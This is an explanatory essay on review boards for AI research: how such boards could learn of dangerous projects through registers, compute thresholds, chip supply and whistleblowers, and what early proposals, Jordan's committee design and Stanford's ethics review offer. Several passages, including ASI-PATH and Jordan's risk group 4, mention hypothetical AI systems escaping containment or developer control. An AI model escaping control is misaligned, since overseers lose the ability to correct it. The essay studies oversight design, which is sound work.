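# Review boards for AI projects as a way to identify who is developing dangerous systems

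## What a review board would have to find out

A review board for AI examines AI projects for danger and can advise on them, restrict them or stop them. Writers on catastrophic risk have proposed such boards since 2004. Medicine and biology already have similar committees, which examine some experiments before scientists carry them out. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) write that a board for AI could disallow certain projects, move money from riskier work to safer work, and set guidelines for publication.

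All of this assumes that the board knows the project exists. A university's ethics committee belongs to the same institution as the researchers it oversees. An AI board would have to oversee companies, universities and government laboratories in many countries, and some of them would prefer not to be noticed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that without visibility into AI development, somebody could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

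Governments have started to build two instruments that could help identify who is developing dangerous systems. A register is an official list of organisations or projects, with prescribed facts about each. A notification duty legally requires a developer to tell an authority that it has met, or will meet, a stated condition. Both rely heavily on developers coming forward. An undeclared project is one that falls under such a rule but that nobody has reported, whether its owners are hiding it or have never heard of the rule.

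### Finding, sorting and acting

A board must find the projects, sort the dangerous ones from the ordinary ones, and act on the result. Barrett and Baum see a weakness in each task: a board could overlook secret projects, it could misjudge how risky a project is, and a board that one country sets up may have no authority over research in another.

Failures at these tasks compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 dangerous projects. The board hears of 80% of them, judges 70% of those correctly, and can stop 90% of those it judges dangerous. Although each rate is at least 70%, the board stops only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50 of the total, or about 50 projects.

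In 24 of the 50 failures, the board misjudged the project, and in about 6 it judged correctly but failed to stop the project. It has files on those 30, so a second reader or a new test could lead someone to re-examine them. The board never discovered the other 20, and it cannot tell from its own records how many it missed. It can audit its judgements and count the orders that developers ignored, but to learn its rate of discovery it needs a count from another source.

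Improving discovery does not always help most. In the example, perfect judgement would raise the number of projects stopped from 50 to 72, while perfect discovery would raise it only to 63. But a board can never stop more projects than it discovers. The three rates probably also affect one another. Projects that a board uncovers against their owners' wishes are likely to be harder to judge and stop, so as the board gets better at finding them, its other two rates may fall.

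If the same hypothetical board also examined 2,000 harmless projects and wrongly flagged 5% of them, its list would contain 100 harmless projects as well as the 56 dangerous ones.

### Ways to learn of a project

The easiest way for a review board to identify developers is self-declaration, in which developers report themselves. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers making high-risk organisations file their research plans in advance, and concedes that this would mainly prevent people from breaking the rules by accident. Compulsory filing also has some use against dishonest developers, because those who skip it will find it harder to claim that they misunderstood the rules. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, add a commercial incentive by requiring businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is on the register.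 Unregistered models would then lose customers, but this incentive would not apply to models that companies keep for their own use.

Funding applications can reach a board before the work begins. Barrett and Baum compare their proposed boards to the US Department of Health and Human Services' review of risky biomedical research, which helps determine whether the department funds a study and which safety procedures the scientists must follow. Applicants disclose their names and plans to the funder because they want the money. Companies that pay for research out of revenue or investors' capital file no such applications, so a board would probably learn little this way about the largest AI developers.

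A review board could learn a lot from the few companies that supply chips and computing. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, by Barnett's figures, and a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs records, large payments and electricity use as traces that a big project leaves. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that five companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. The board would need to watch more than the famous laboratories, because the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at that time, according to Epoch AI. A buyer who wants to stay hidden can also work through shell companies or use older chips, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge.

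Public sources include research papers, product announcements, performance rankings, building permits and satellite images. Anyone can use them without legal powers. They show what someone chose to publish or could not hide, so they are useful for studying well-known companies but poor for studying secretive ones.

Reports from a project's staff come from the people who know most about it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They conclude that a reporting programme will work better if it pays whistleblowers, protects them, accepts anonymous reports, has enough staff and money, and advises people who are still deciding whether to speak. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. A covert project can make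 detection harder by staying small, since a team of five has few potential informants.

Inspection is the most intrusive channel. Inspectors can interview staff, read records and count chips, but they must first know where to go. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher cites this as a precedent for placing auditors in AI companies, though nuclear power plants are hard to hide. For AI, inspection is mostly useful for checking what a developer has declared or following up a suspicion that arose through another channel.

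### The facts a board would want

Once a board knows of a project, it needs enough information to judge the project and to act. The table lists the main items and their uses.

| Fact | What the board could do with it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the developer | Know whom to question and who answers for the project in law |
| Owners | See who controls the developer, and connect projects that share a parent company |
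| Location of staff and machines | Establish which country's law applies and where to send inspectors |
| Computing power | Estimate how large a model the developer could train |
| Planned training runs | Review a model before it exists |
| Test results | Judge what a model can do, such as help with weapons or deceive its users |
| Safety measures | Decide what further precautions to demand |

Published proposals vary in how much of this they would collect. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) covers development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. McKernon and colleagues want basic information on the developer, the model's size, the computing power and data used to develop it, the hardware, the security arrangements and the results of any tests. They would keep the burden light by relying mostly on information that developers already hold. At a minimum,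 Barnett wants compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware.

The sharper disagreement is about timing. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before deploying it. Barnett argues that governments most likely have to prevent a catastrophically dangerous model from being trained at all, because nobody can verify afterwards that its developer has deleted every copy, and because a few chips are enough to run a model that took thousands to train. If Barnett is right, planned training runs are the most valuable row in the table, and a register that collects nothing until deployment would be too late to help prevent the training.

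### Training compute

Recent laws rely on training compute more than on the other facts a board would need. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model, and it is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators use these thresholds because, as Epoch AI explains, training compute is a useful proxy for what a model can do, and models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests.

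The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a rule of thumb for large language models of the standard design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

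Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below New York's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of similar size, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

A board that knows about the machines but not the model can use a second method from the European Commission, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the model in the example would occupy 10,000 chips for about 84 days. A data centre's operator would know about a job of that size.

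The accuracy of the estimate depends on who makes it. The European Commission expects a developer's figure to be accurate to within 30%, which for the example gives a range of roughly 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds. Outsiders often lack the parameter and token counts and must work backwards from test scores. When Epoch AI checked that method against models with known training compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. A fivefold error would put the example as low as 0.7 × 10^25 or as high as 1.8 × 10^26, so an outside observer could conclude that neither threshold applied, or that both did.

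A review board would also have to decide which computing to count. The European Commission includes the computing a developer uses to generate private artificial training data, even data it throws away. It leaves out exploratory research that improves a model only through what the researchers learn, so a laboratory could run a large programme of such experiments without adding to the official total.

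A fixed computing threshold gets worse over time at separating dangerous models from ordinary ones. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Many of those will be far behind the leading systems, and a board would have to examine them or raise the threshold.

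### What "dangerous" has meant

Legislators describe the danger in terms of harm but use size to decide who must report. European Union law calls the danger "systemic risk", which the European Commission says includes risks to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over a model. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the law presumes such a risk above the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

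New York's wording is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Under this law, a frontier developer is an organisation that trains or starts to train a model above the state's compute threshold, whether or not anything it has built has caused harm.

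Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model more broadly, as one that can cause catastrophic harm directly, that can substantially help to develop a model that could, or that someone could modify to do either. This definition would include a system that is good at AI research but otherwise harmless.

The early proposals concerned research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Barrett and Baum worried about a system that could improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeded human intelligence. On this view, a project's danger depended on what it might lead to, and a board could learn little about that from the project's current size.

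This older meaning makes the board's first task much harder. Scher cites an earlier study which found that around half of the technical innovations behind two large language models had needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 operations. That is one ten-thousandth of the European threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A board looking for AGI research would have to look for the researchers, and Scher estimates there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

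## The first proposals: Posner, Yampolskiy and Fox, Wilson and their critics

Three proposals published between 2004 and 2013 set out how a review board might deal with catastrophically dangerous research. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, proposed a federal board in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book about disasters of every kind. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Yampolskiy and Fox, proposed expert boards for AI alone. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) proposed a treaty on AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology.

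| | Posner | Yampolskiy and Fox | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes forward | Scientists with projects in dangerous fields | Anyone proposing AI research | Laboratories above a threshold of danger |
| Who judges | A federal board | AI experts with training in ethics | Scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives from many countries |
| Test | "Undue risk" to human survival | Whether the work might lead to AGI | "Reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk is unacceptable |
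| Powers | Forbid the project | Supervise it, limit its funds, or ban some or all of it | Oblige member states to restrict or prohibit the technology |

### Posner's board and the price of extinction

AI hardly figured in Posner's plans. Parson (2007) writes in *The Big One* that Posner quickly dismissed superintelligent machines because they would need decades of further scientific progress. In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed that Posner gave AI so little attention. An AI laboratory would have come before Posner's board only if somebody had added AI to the list of dangerous fields.

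Posner's main example of risky research was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had considered whether its collisions could create a strangelet, a speck of unusual matter that might convert everything it touched until it consumed the Earth. According to *Risky Business*, Rosen's (2004) hostile review of the book for *Slate*, Posner valued human extinction at a loss of $600 trillion and put the annual chance of this accident at 1 in 10 million. Posner acknowledged that the figures were arbitrary. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, which a board could compare with the value of the experiments.

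The result depends heavily on the probability. Parson writes that Brookhaven's own assessors put the upper limit at 1 in 500,000 a year, but got limits of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under other assumptions. At Posner's price for extinction, those last two limits imply expected losses of $12 billion and $1,200 a year. A board could reasonably close the collider or ignore the risk, depending on which estimate it used. The Harvard Crimson reported that physicists at Harvard rejected Posner's calculation.

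The assessors could at least set an upper limit on the probability of an accident, because cosmic rays have struck the unshielded Moon for billions of years without destroying it. No such natural record exists for AI. The collider was also easy to find, since Congress was paying about $2 billion for it. A board reviewing projects like this one would have no difficulty finding them, though it would have trouble judging them.

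### Ethics review for AGI research

Yampolskiy and Fox modeled their proposal on the institutional review boards that have overseen medical and social research at universities since the 1970s. They believe these boards have changed how scientists run experiments despite having little formal power. They also cite the safety guidelines that biologists drew up at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Scientists largely followed those guidelines for decades, although breaking them could have brought a competitive advantage.

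An AI board would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, meaning a system for one kind of task, or might lead to AGI. Yampolskiy and Fox give mail sorting and spellchecking as examples of narrow AI, and see no existential risk in such work. They call AGI research unethical unless careful safety design comes first, because an AGI could improve itself and outcompete humans for the resources they need. They also worry that an AGI modelled on the human mind might be able to suffer, which would make some experiments on it wrong.

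A board following this plan would have to judge safety as well as generality. Yampolskiy and Fox would ideally like a mathematical proof that a system will keep safe goals as it improves itself, but they admit that nobody knew how to produce one. A board that insisted on such a proof in 2012 would have had to refuse every AGI project. Supervision and funding limits would be milder options, but Yampolskiy and Fox do not explain which projects should get which measure.

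### A treaty with compulsory registration

Wilson would shift the burden of proof. A body of experts would examine the available data on a technology. If they found reasonable grounds for concern, every member state would have to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until scientists understood the risks better. Its developers might then have to rebut the concern before they could continue. Even when no amount of research could establish the probability of a disaster, the experts could demand fairly cheap precautions against the worst outcome. Wilson's example for AI is an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system that controls weapons.

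Of the three proposals, Wilson's goes furthest in explaining how the reviewers would learn what laboratories were doing. Laboratories whose research passed a threshold of danger would register internationally, give notice of certain activities and open their records to inspectors. Wilson borrows this from a 2002 American law that requires food manufacturers to register with the Food and Drug Administration. Scientists would have to monitor their colleagues and supervisors, and privately funded work would face the same rules as government work. Wilson would also limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what the authorities could effectively oversee.

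These duties still depend on laboratories recognising that they have passed the threshold. A biologist might only need to check whether a virus is on a list. Wilson leaves the experts to set an equivalent threshold for AI, but in 2013 they would have had no obvious unit to use. Legislators have since settled on training compute, which has the drawbacks already described.

There was also no obvious organisation to run the treaty. Wilson considered the United Nations and the World Health Organization, which had concluded only one treaty, on tobacco. According to an article published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, AI seemed to fall outside the mandate of the UN's environment programme, and a new international body might be the best option.

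### Where a board could break the chain

Barrett and Baum built a model called ASI-PATH, which sets out how an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might cause a catastrophe and where people could intervene. By ASI they mean an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model's main structure is a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, with its possible causes below it and their own causes below them. Causes are joined by AND gates, where all of them must happen, or OR gates, where any one is enough.

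In ASI-PATH, six conditions must all hold before a catastrophe occurs:

- Superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible.
- Someone creates a "seed AI", which is able to begin that process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Review boards appear at two points in the tree. They can stop a project, or persuade funders to stop paying for it, before anyone creates a seed AI. Less drastically, they can let the project continue on condition that it includes some form of containment, such as software that only allows the AI to answer questions.

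Preventing the creation of a seed AI is difficult because this part of the tree has several routes under OR gates. Suppose three independent routes each have a 10% chance of producing a seed AI (these figures are again invented). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If a board closed two routes completely but overlooked the third, a 10% chance would remain.

Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the board to each route, because a board might influence some more than others. They suggest that boards could work better for AI that partly imitates the human brain, which may require large dedicated projects, than for AI that emerges from networks such as the internet, where there might be no project to review. They don't quantify the strength of any of these influences.

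Yampolskiy and Fox's test would probably miss some of their routes. One is an AI that is worse than humans at most things but unusually good at programming and AI research. It would look narrow but could begin to improve itself. Another is a complete emulation of a human brain, which starts with a very detailed scan. The neuroscientists who develop the scanner might never think of applying to an AI board.

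Barrett and Baum took two of their worries about review boards, misjudged risk and secret projects, from *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy that brought the three early proposals together. Barrett and Baum's third worry is that a national board lacks authority abroad. They point to Wilson's treaty as a possible remedy for this but suggest none for secret projects.

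### Telling dangerous research from ordinary research

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Towards Friendliness* (2012), by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, argues that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI. If that is right, a board trying to restrict AGI research must either interfere with a good deal of ordinary software or let some AGI research through.

Some projects would be easy to classify even though the line is blurred. A board could safely approve a mail-sorting machine, and it could recognise a project whose leaders say they are building AGI. Medical boards already vary their scrutiny. Under American rules, some low-risk studies are exempt, others get a quick review, and the rest go before the full board. For an AI board, however, some of the most important projects may be hard to classify.

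Language models are a good test of the review board that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted. In April 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They had trained a network for a month on four graphics chips to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. If they had first submitted the plan to such a board, it would have seen a modest experiment in predicting text, similar to spellchecking, which was one of Yampolskiy and Fox's examples of harmless research.

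The results were more interesting than the plan. One unit in the trained network tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to do so. An alert board might have taken this as a sign that predicting text could teach a network other skills, but it would have had to decide before the experiment was run.

Two months later, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind later large language models. They tested it mainly on translation and estimated that their largest version took 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, more than 10,000 times as many. It could translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each task. A board in 2017 could have understood the transformer's design without foreseeing that enlarging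 it would produce these abilities.

In December 2017, researchers at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which showed that the errors of several kinds of neural network, including language models, fell predictably as the training data grew. A review board could have concluded from this that larger language models would predict text better, but not which new skills would come with better prediction.

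The outcome would therefore have depended on how the board read Yampolskiy and Fox's test, which requires it to identify research that "may potentially lead to" AGI. The board would have approved both projects as narrow AI on a strict reading, but on a broad one it would have restricted them, along with much of the rest of machine learning. NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 3,000 papers in 2017, many of them on methods that might have applied to a wide range of tasks.

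The board might have done better by looking at the applicants as well as their plans. OpenAI was already saying publicly that it wanted to build AGI, which would have been a reason to watch its language research even when a particular experiment looked harmless. But the board would have had no such reason to single out the Google team, whose stated subject was translation.

A board could also approve research in stages and require a new application whenever a developer wanted to train a much larger version of a model. A board considering GPT-3 in early 2020 would have had the results of two earlier models in OpenAI's GPT series. This better evidence would have made supervision more useful than an early ban. But the board would have had to stay in contact with the developers for years, and somebody would have had to tell it each time the model grew.

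### Handing the lead to the less careful

One objection to review boards is that careless developers may get ahead if only careful ones submit to review. Wilson accepts much of this objection and uses it to argue for a global treaty. The American physicist Richard Seed threatened to move his human cloning work to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Wilson also fears that regulation in only some countries would leave "rogue states" with a monopoly on dangerous technologies.

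Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, doubt that every country would agree to such regulation and enforce it, so risky research could continue wherever the rules did not apply. They mention covert action by security agencies as another option, and cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which reportedly targeted Iran's nuclear programme. This might delay a dangerous project, but it could also make the project's leaders more determined and give others a reason to hide.

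Review does more damage when the race is close. If it delays a careful laboratory by three months, a laboratory that began a year ahead of a careless rival would still be nine months ahead, but one that began two months ahead would be a month behind. The delay might still be worthwhile if the board found a serious fault in the careful laboratory's system, because even a careful laboratory can build something unsafe.

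If a laboratory that avoids review depends on what its competitors publish, slowing their research would also slow its own. Wilson's proposal to require scientists to remove sensitive details from their papers would strengthen this effect. A rival with its own ideas and equipment would be much less affected, but researchers disagree about whether anyone could build advanced AI that way in secret.

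The Asilomar guidelines are the best evidence Yampolskiy and Fox have that competitors will accept restraint. But modern AI companies have more money at stake than university biologists had in 1975, so they have more to gain by breaking the rules. They also publish less, so their competitors are less likely to notice if they do.

### Who would check the board

Rosen's main complaint is that Posner was "addicted to the rule of experts". People differ over how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and Rosen thinks only politics can settle such differences. *Mises Daily*, a libertarian publication, objected more broadly that each of Posner's remedies would give more power to the state, which it considered the greatest danger to human life.

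Parson is more sympathetic to Posner but shares some of Rosen's doubts. Deciding whether to run the collider means deciding what risks a society will accept for the sake of knowledge, and Parson does not believe that adding up what individuals would pay can answer that. People also cannot each choose separately, because everyone would share the consequences. On this view, experts can advise on how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority to decide what probability is acceptable.

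Wilson's answer is to build checks into the treaty. Civil society representatives would sit among the experts, who would have to consider public comments before making any major, non-urgent decision. Member states could overrule the experts by a simple or two-thirds majority. Wilson also proposes national "science courts", or an international court where citizens could bring disputes over dangerous technologies. For some activities, a technology's promoters would have to convince the court that it posed no unacceptable risk.

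Some of these checks could weaken the board as well as restrain it. A majority of governments could overrule the experts because a technology was profitable. The courts seem better suited to citizens who think research is too dangerous than to scientists who think the board has wrongly stopped them. If developers had to file their plans in advance, the board would hold every competitor's commercial secrets, so it would need safeguards against leaks and favouritism.

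Without a review board, scientists judge the safety of their own work. Wilson gives the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose scientists assessed their own collider and found no significant risk, though other experts disagreed. The collider has caused no catastrophe, but Wilson argues that the wish for profit or discovery can influence scientists' assessments, sometimes without their noticing. An AI company judging its own product has similar incentives.

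### Paying for safety instead

The law professor John McGinnis, in *Accelerating AI* (2010), preferred funding to prohibition. He wanted the American government to support research into safe AI, with panels of experts choosing the projects. The funding would give researchers a reason to come forward, and it could do some good even if the government did not find every dangerous project.

Barrett and Baum list safety research among their interventions and note that people can encourage it informally, without setting up an institution. But a funder must still know whether a particular piece of work would raise or lower the risk, which is much the same judgement a review board has to make. Researchers also disagree about which approaches to safety are best, and some approaches might take longer to develop than superintelligence.

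The two policies are compatible. Yampolskiy and Fox want boards to restrict AGI research, and they also want more safety research, as long as its risks are not out of proportion to its benefits. Through funding, the government would learn most about the scientists who wanted its help, since a wealthy company that did not want scrutiny could choose not to apply.

### Work that never becomes a proposal

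Yampolskiy and Fox assume that research reaches the board as a proposal. This fits universities, where scientists write proposals to get funding or ethical approval. American ethics rules apply mainly to research that federal agencies fund or regulate, which gives universities a strong reason to comply. But companies now do most frontier AI work, and they can begin a project without asking anyone outside the company. Google, for example, would have had no reason in 2017 to send its translation research to a university's board.

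Posner's plan has a similar weakness, because a legal duty to submit dangerous projects works only if somebody recognises a project as dangerous and submits it. Wilson's treaty would cover companies too, but it relies on them to register.

A company's work may also be hard to divide into proposals. Its engineers may test hundreds of small changes, combine the ones that help, and use them in a large training run months later. A board that reviewed every experiment would have far too much to read. The plan for a large training run is probably the closest thing to a research proposal, but by the time the company writes one, it may already have made most of the discoveries that a board looking for AGI research would want to examine.

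## Jordan's design for AI research committees, and boards tried at Stanford and Axon

The early proposals left open how a review board would run from day to day. Sara Jordan, then chair of Virginia Tech's Center for Public Administration and Policy, filled in many of the details in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019). She started from committees that American scientists already know, which review research on people, animals, and modified genetic material. By September 2019 the US government had 11,913 human-research committees and 1,362 biosafety committees on its registers.

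Under Jordan's plan, each institution would set up a local committee for AI research and register it with a government office. The institution would also sign an assurance, a formal promise to follow the rules, and name an official responsible for the committee's work. Local committees would pass serious cases to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise. Jordan considered having one federal body review everything, which would make it clear who was accountable, but expected the number of projects to overwhelm it.

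The committees would judge the risk of harm from particular projects, not whether AI research is worthwhile. They would not review basic research with only a hypothetical connection to future AI. This exemption would spare many scientists needless paperwork, but it would probably also cover the brain-scanning work that Barrett and Baum saw as part of one route to superintelligence.

### Risk groups and levels of review

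Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups by how much harm they can do and whether it can be prevented or treated. Jordan drew up two similar scales, one for AI programs and one for autonomous systems such as vehicles and robots.

| Group | Effect on people or animals | Example of an AI program | Example of an autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to welfare or decision-making | A game that adjusts to the player's performance | A robot vacuum cleaner |
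| 2 | Limited interference if nobody takes precautions in time | Autocorrect, or diagnostic software that weakens doctors' own skills | A car that drives itself but sometimes needs a human to take over |
| 3 | Significant interference, so developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | An AI that bonds emotionally with people | A car that needs no human driver under certain conditions |
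| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures a distant prospect | A superintelligence that copies itself and escapes control | A fully autonomous humanoid robot |

Jordan ranks projects by their effects rather than their size or ability, so some of the results are odd. Yampolskiy and Fox treated spellchecking as harmless, but Jordan puts autocorrect in group 2 because it may erode people's ability to write correctly. None of the four definitions mentions weapons, which Jordan handles separately. Jordan would prefer the federal committee to review AI work that could strengthen weapons or that aims at surveillance.

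In Jordan's design, the amount of review depends on the risk group and on where and how the researchers will use the system. The levels of review run from exemption to full federal review.

| Review | Examples |
|---|---|
| None | Classroom demonstrations on systems with no network connection; buying a commercial system to study it |
| Notify the local committee before starting | Taking apart an existing system in a laboratory to see how it works |
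| Local approval before starting | First tests of a learning algorithm that has no contact with people or animals |
| Approval from the local committee and from the human- or animal-research committee, with federal advice | Trials of self-correcting algorithms on monitored volunteers in a controlled setting |
| Local review, with federal advice on containment | Deploying a self-correcting or self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
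| Local and federal review | Deploying a system that lacks reliable kill switches; projects in group 4 |

The exemption for commercial systems made more sense in 2019, when it covered fairly weak products. A university that applied it literally today would exempt studies of some of the most capable models in the world.

### A self-correcting agent goes to committee

Suppose a university team wants to train an agent that corrects its own mistakes while working on a network the researchers only loosely control. The project closely resembles one of Jordan's own examples and belongs in group 3.

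The team would begin by filling in the committee's review form. Jordan wants the form to cover at least:

- the researchers and their expertise
- the systems they will produce and any people who will interact with them
- the expected risks and benefits
- the project's duration and locations
- network access and cybersecurity
- links with industry and conflicts of interest
- plans for sharing the results
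- possible dual use (harmful as well as beneficial applications) or export restrictions

The local committee would have at least seven members, including experts in designing and programming AI and at least one person from outside the university. As AI became more capable, Jordan would add a member to speak for the AI, much as vets do for animals on animal-research committees.

Because the agent could correct itself and reach a network, the local committee would ask the federal one for advice on containment. The federal committee might suggest that the team start by working on a closed network. If the agent would interact with people, the university's human-research board might also review the project.

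The public would learn about the project from a database modelled on clinical trial registers, which list each trial's location, duration and funding sources. Jordan expects some conflict with trade secrets but notes that ways have been found to protect drug companies' secrets in trial registers. The federal committee could also publish its hearings and decisions, as its biological counterpart did. So a journalist could find out that the university was training a self-correcting agent, who was paying for it, and when the work would end. Jordan does not say how much of the risk assessment would be public.

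Small changes to the plan could greatly reduce the amount of review. If the team used an isolated network and involved no people, local approval might be enough. The team might also argue that it was only training a self-correcting system, since Jordan's example concerns deploying one. Group 3 projects appear at three levels of review, and the committee would have to decide which of Jordan's examples the agent most resembled.

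The form has no specific question about training compute. Jordan wants the committee's staff to track amendments, but they would learn that the agent had grown only if the team told them. Any review based on researchers' descriptions of their own work has the same problem. As Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) points out, institutions can apply their policies precisely only if researchers give them accurate information.

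### Stanford ties review to money

Stanford University has run an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) for AI research since 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed it to fill a gap in the existing system, describe its first year in *ESR*. Under federal guidance, human-research boards are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so they decline to review a lot of AI research, even if the results could harm society.

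The ESR works through a grant programme at the university's AI institute:

1. Applicants attach a short statement about the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world. They also explain how the design of the research will reduce those risks.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund and forwards them to the ESR.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
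4. The panel either clears a proposal or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The institute releases the money once the process is complete. It keeps the final decision, even if the panel recommends against funding.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, or 39% of the total, but eventually supported all 41. The researchers may have fixed the problems, or the panel may have been reluctant to refuse its colleagues; the totals are consistent with either explanation.

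One of the small proposals was for sensors that could detect stress in workers. The applicants recognised that oppressive employers or governments might misuse the technology but offered no specific protection. When the panel pressed them, they explained how they would protect their data, but not what would happen after a company commercialised the sensors. They eventually promised that every paper from the project would describe the system's privacy features and why they mattered. The panel accepted this, although the promise would not bind a company that later built the product.

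On 26 of the 35 small proposals, the panel raised at least one issue that was not in the researchers' statement. Some early applicants named a risk but then argued that it was unlikely, so the ESR began requiring applicants to say what they would do about the risks they named. Both findings count against any system that relies on researchers to declare their own risks.

Researchers generally liked the process. The survey drew responses from 23 of the 35 projects with small grants. Of those who answered, 58% thought the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose proposals the panel had not sent back would do so only if they had to. Because so few people answered, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is wide, from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review*.

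In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name a specific change to their project, and one of these was considering reorganising the research around privacy. Six more expected the review to influence work that was still at an early stage. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes before the review and had no comparison group. A few applicants had chosen this grant because of the ethics process, so the results may be too favourable.

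In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, by November 2024. The letter does not update the survey or report how many proposals the panel sent back. It does describe a project closer to the dangers the early authors had in mind. A team planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be, and realised from the examples in the ESR's form that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted federal officials, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help.

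Most of the ESR's work concerns other kinds of harm. The panel raised concerns about bias in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the first year's concerns into 14 categories, none of them specifically about losing control of an AI system. A panel looking for catastrophic risks would need different questions and probably different experts, though it could use the same control over funding.

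### Review after the work is finished

Conferences also review research for ethics, but usually much later. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

Nishi and colleagues examined whether researchers changed their work after a flag, once the original reviewers no longer had influence over them. They searched for later versions of 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, found 446, and compared each pair by hand. In 217 cases they saw no change related to the concern, and in 153 the authors had mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76 papers, or 17%, showed a relevant change to the methods or procedures, such as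 a new safety evaluation or tighter control over data.

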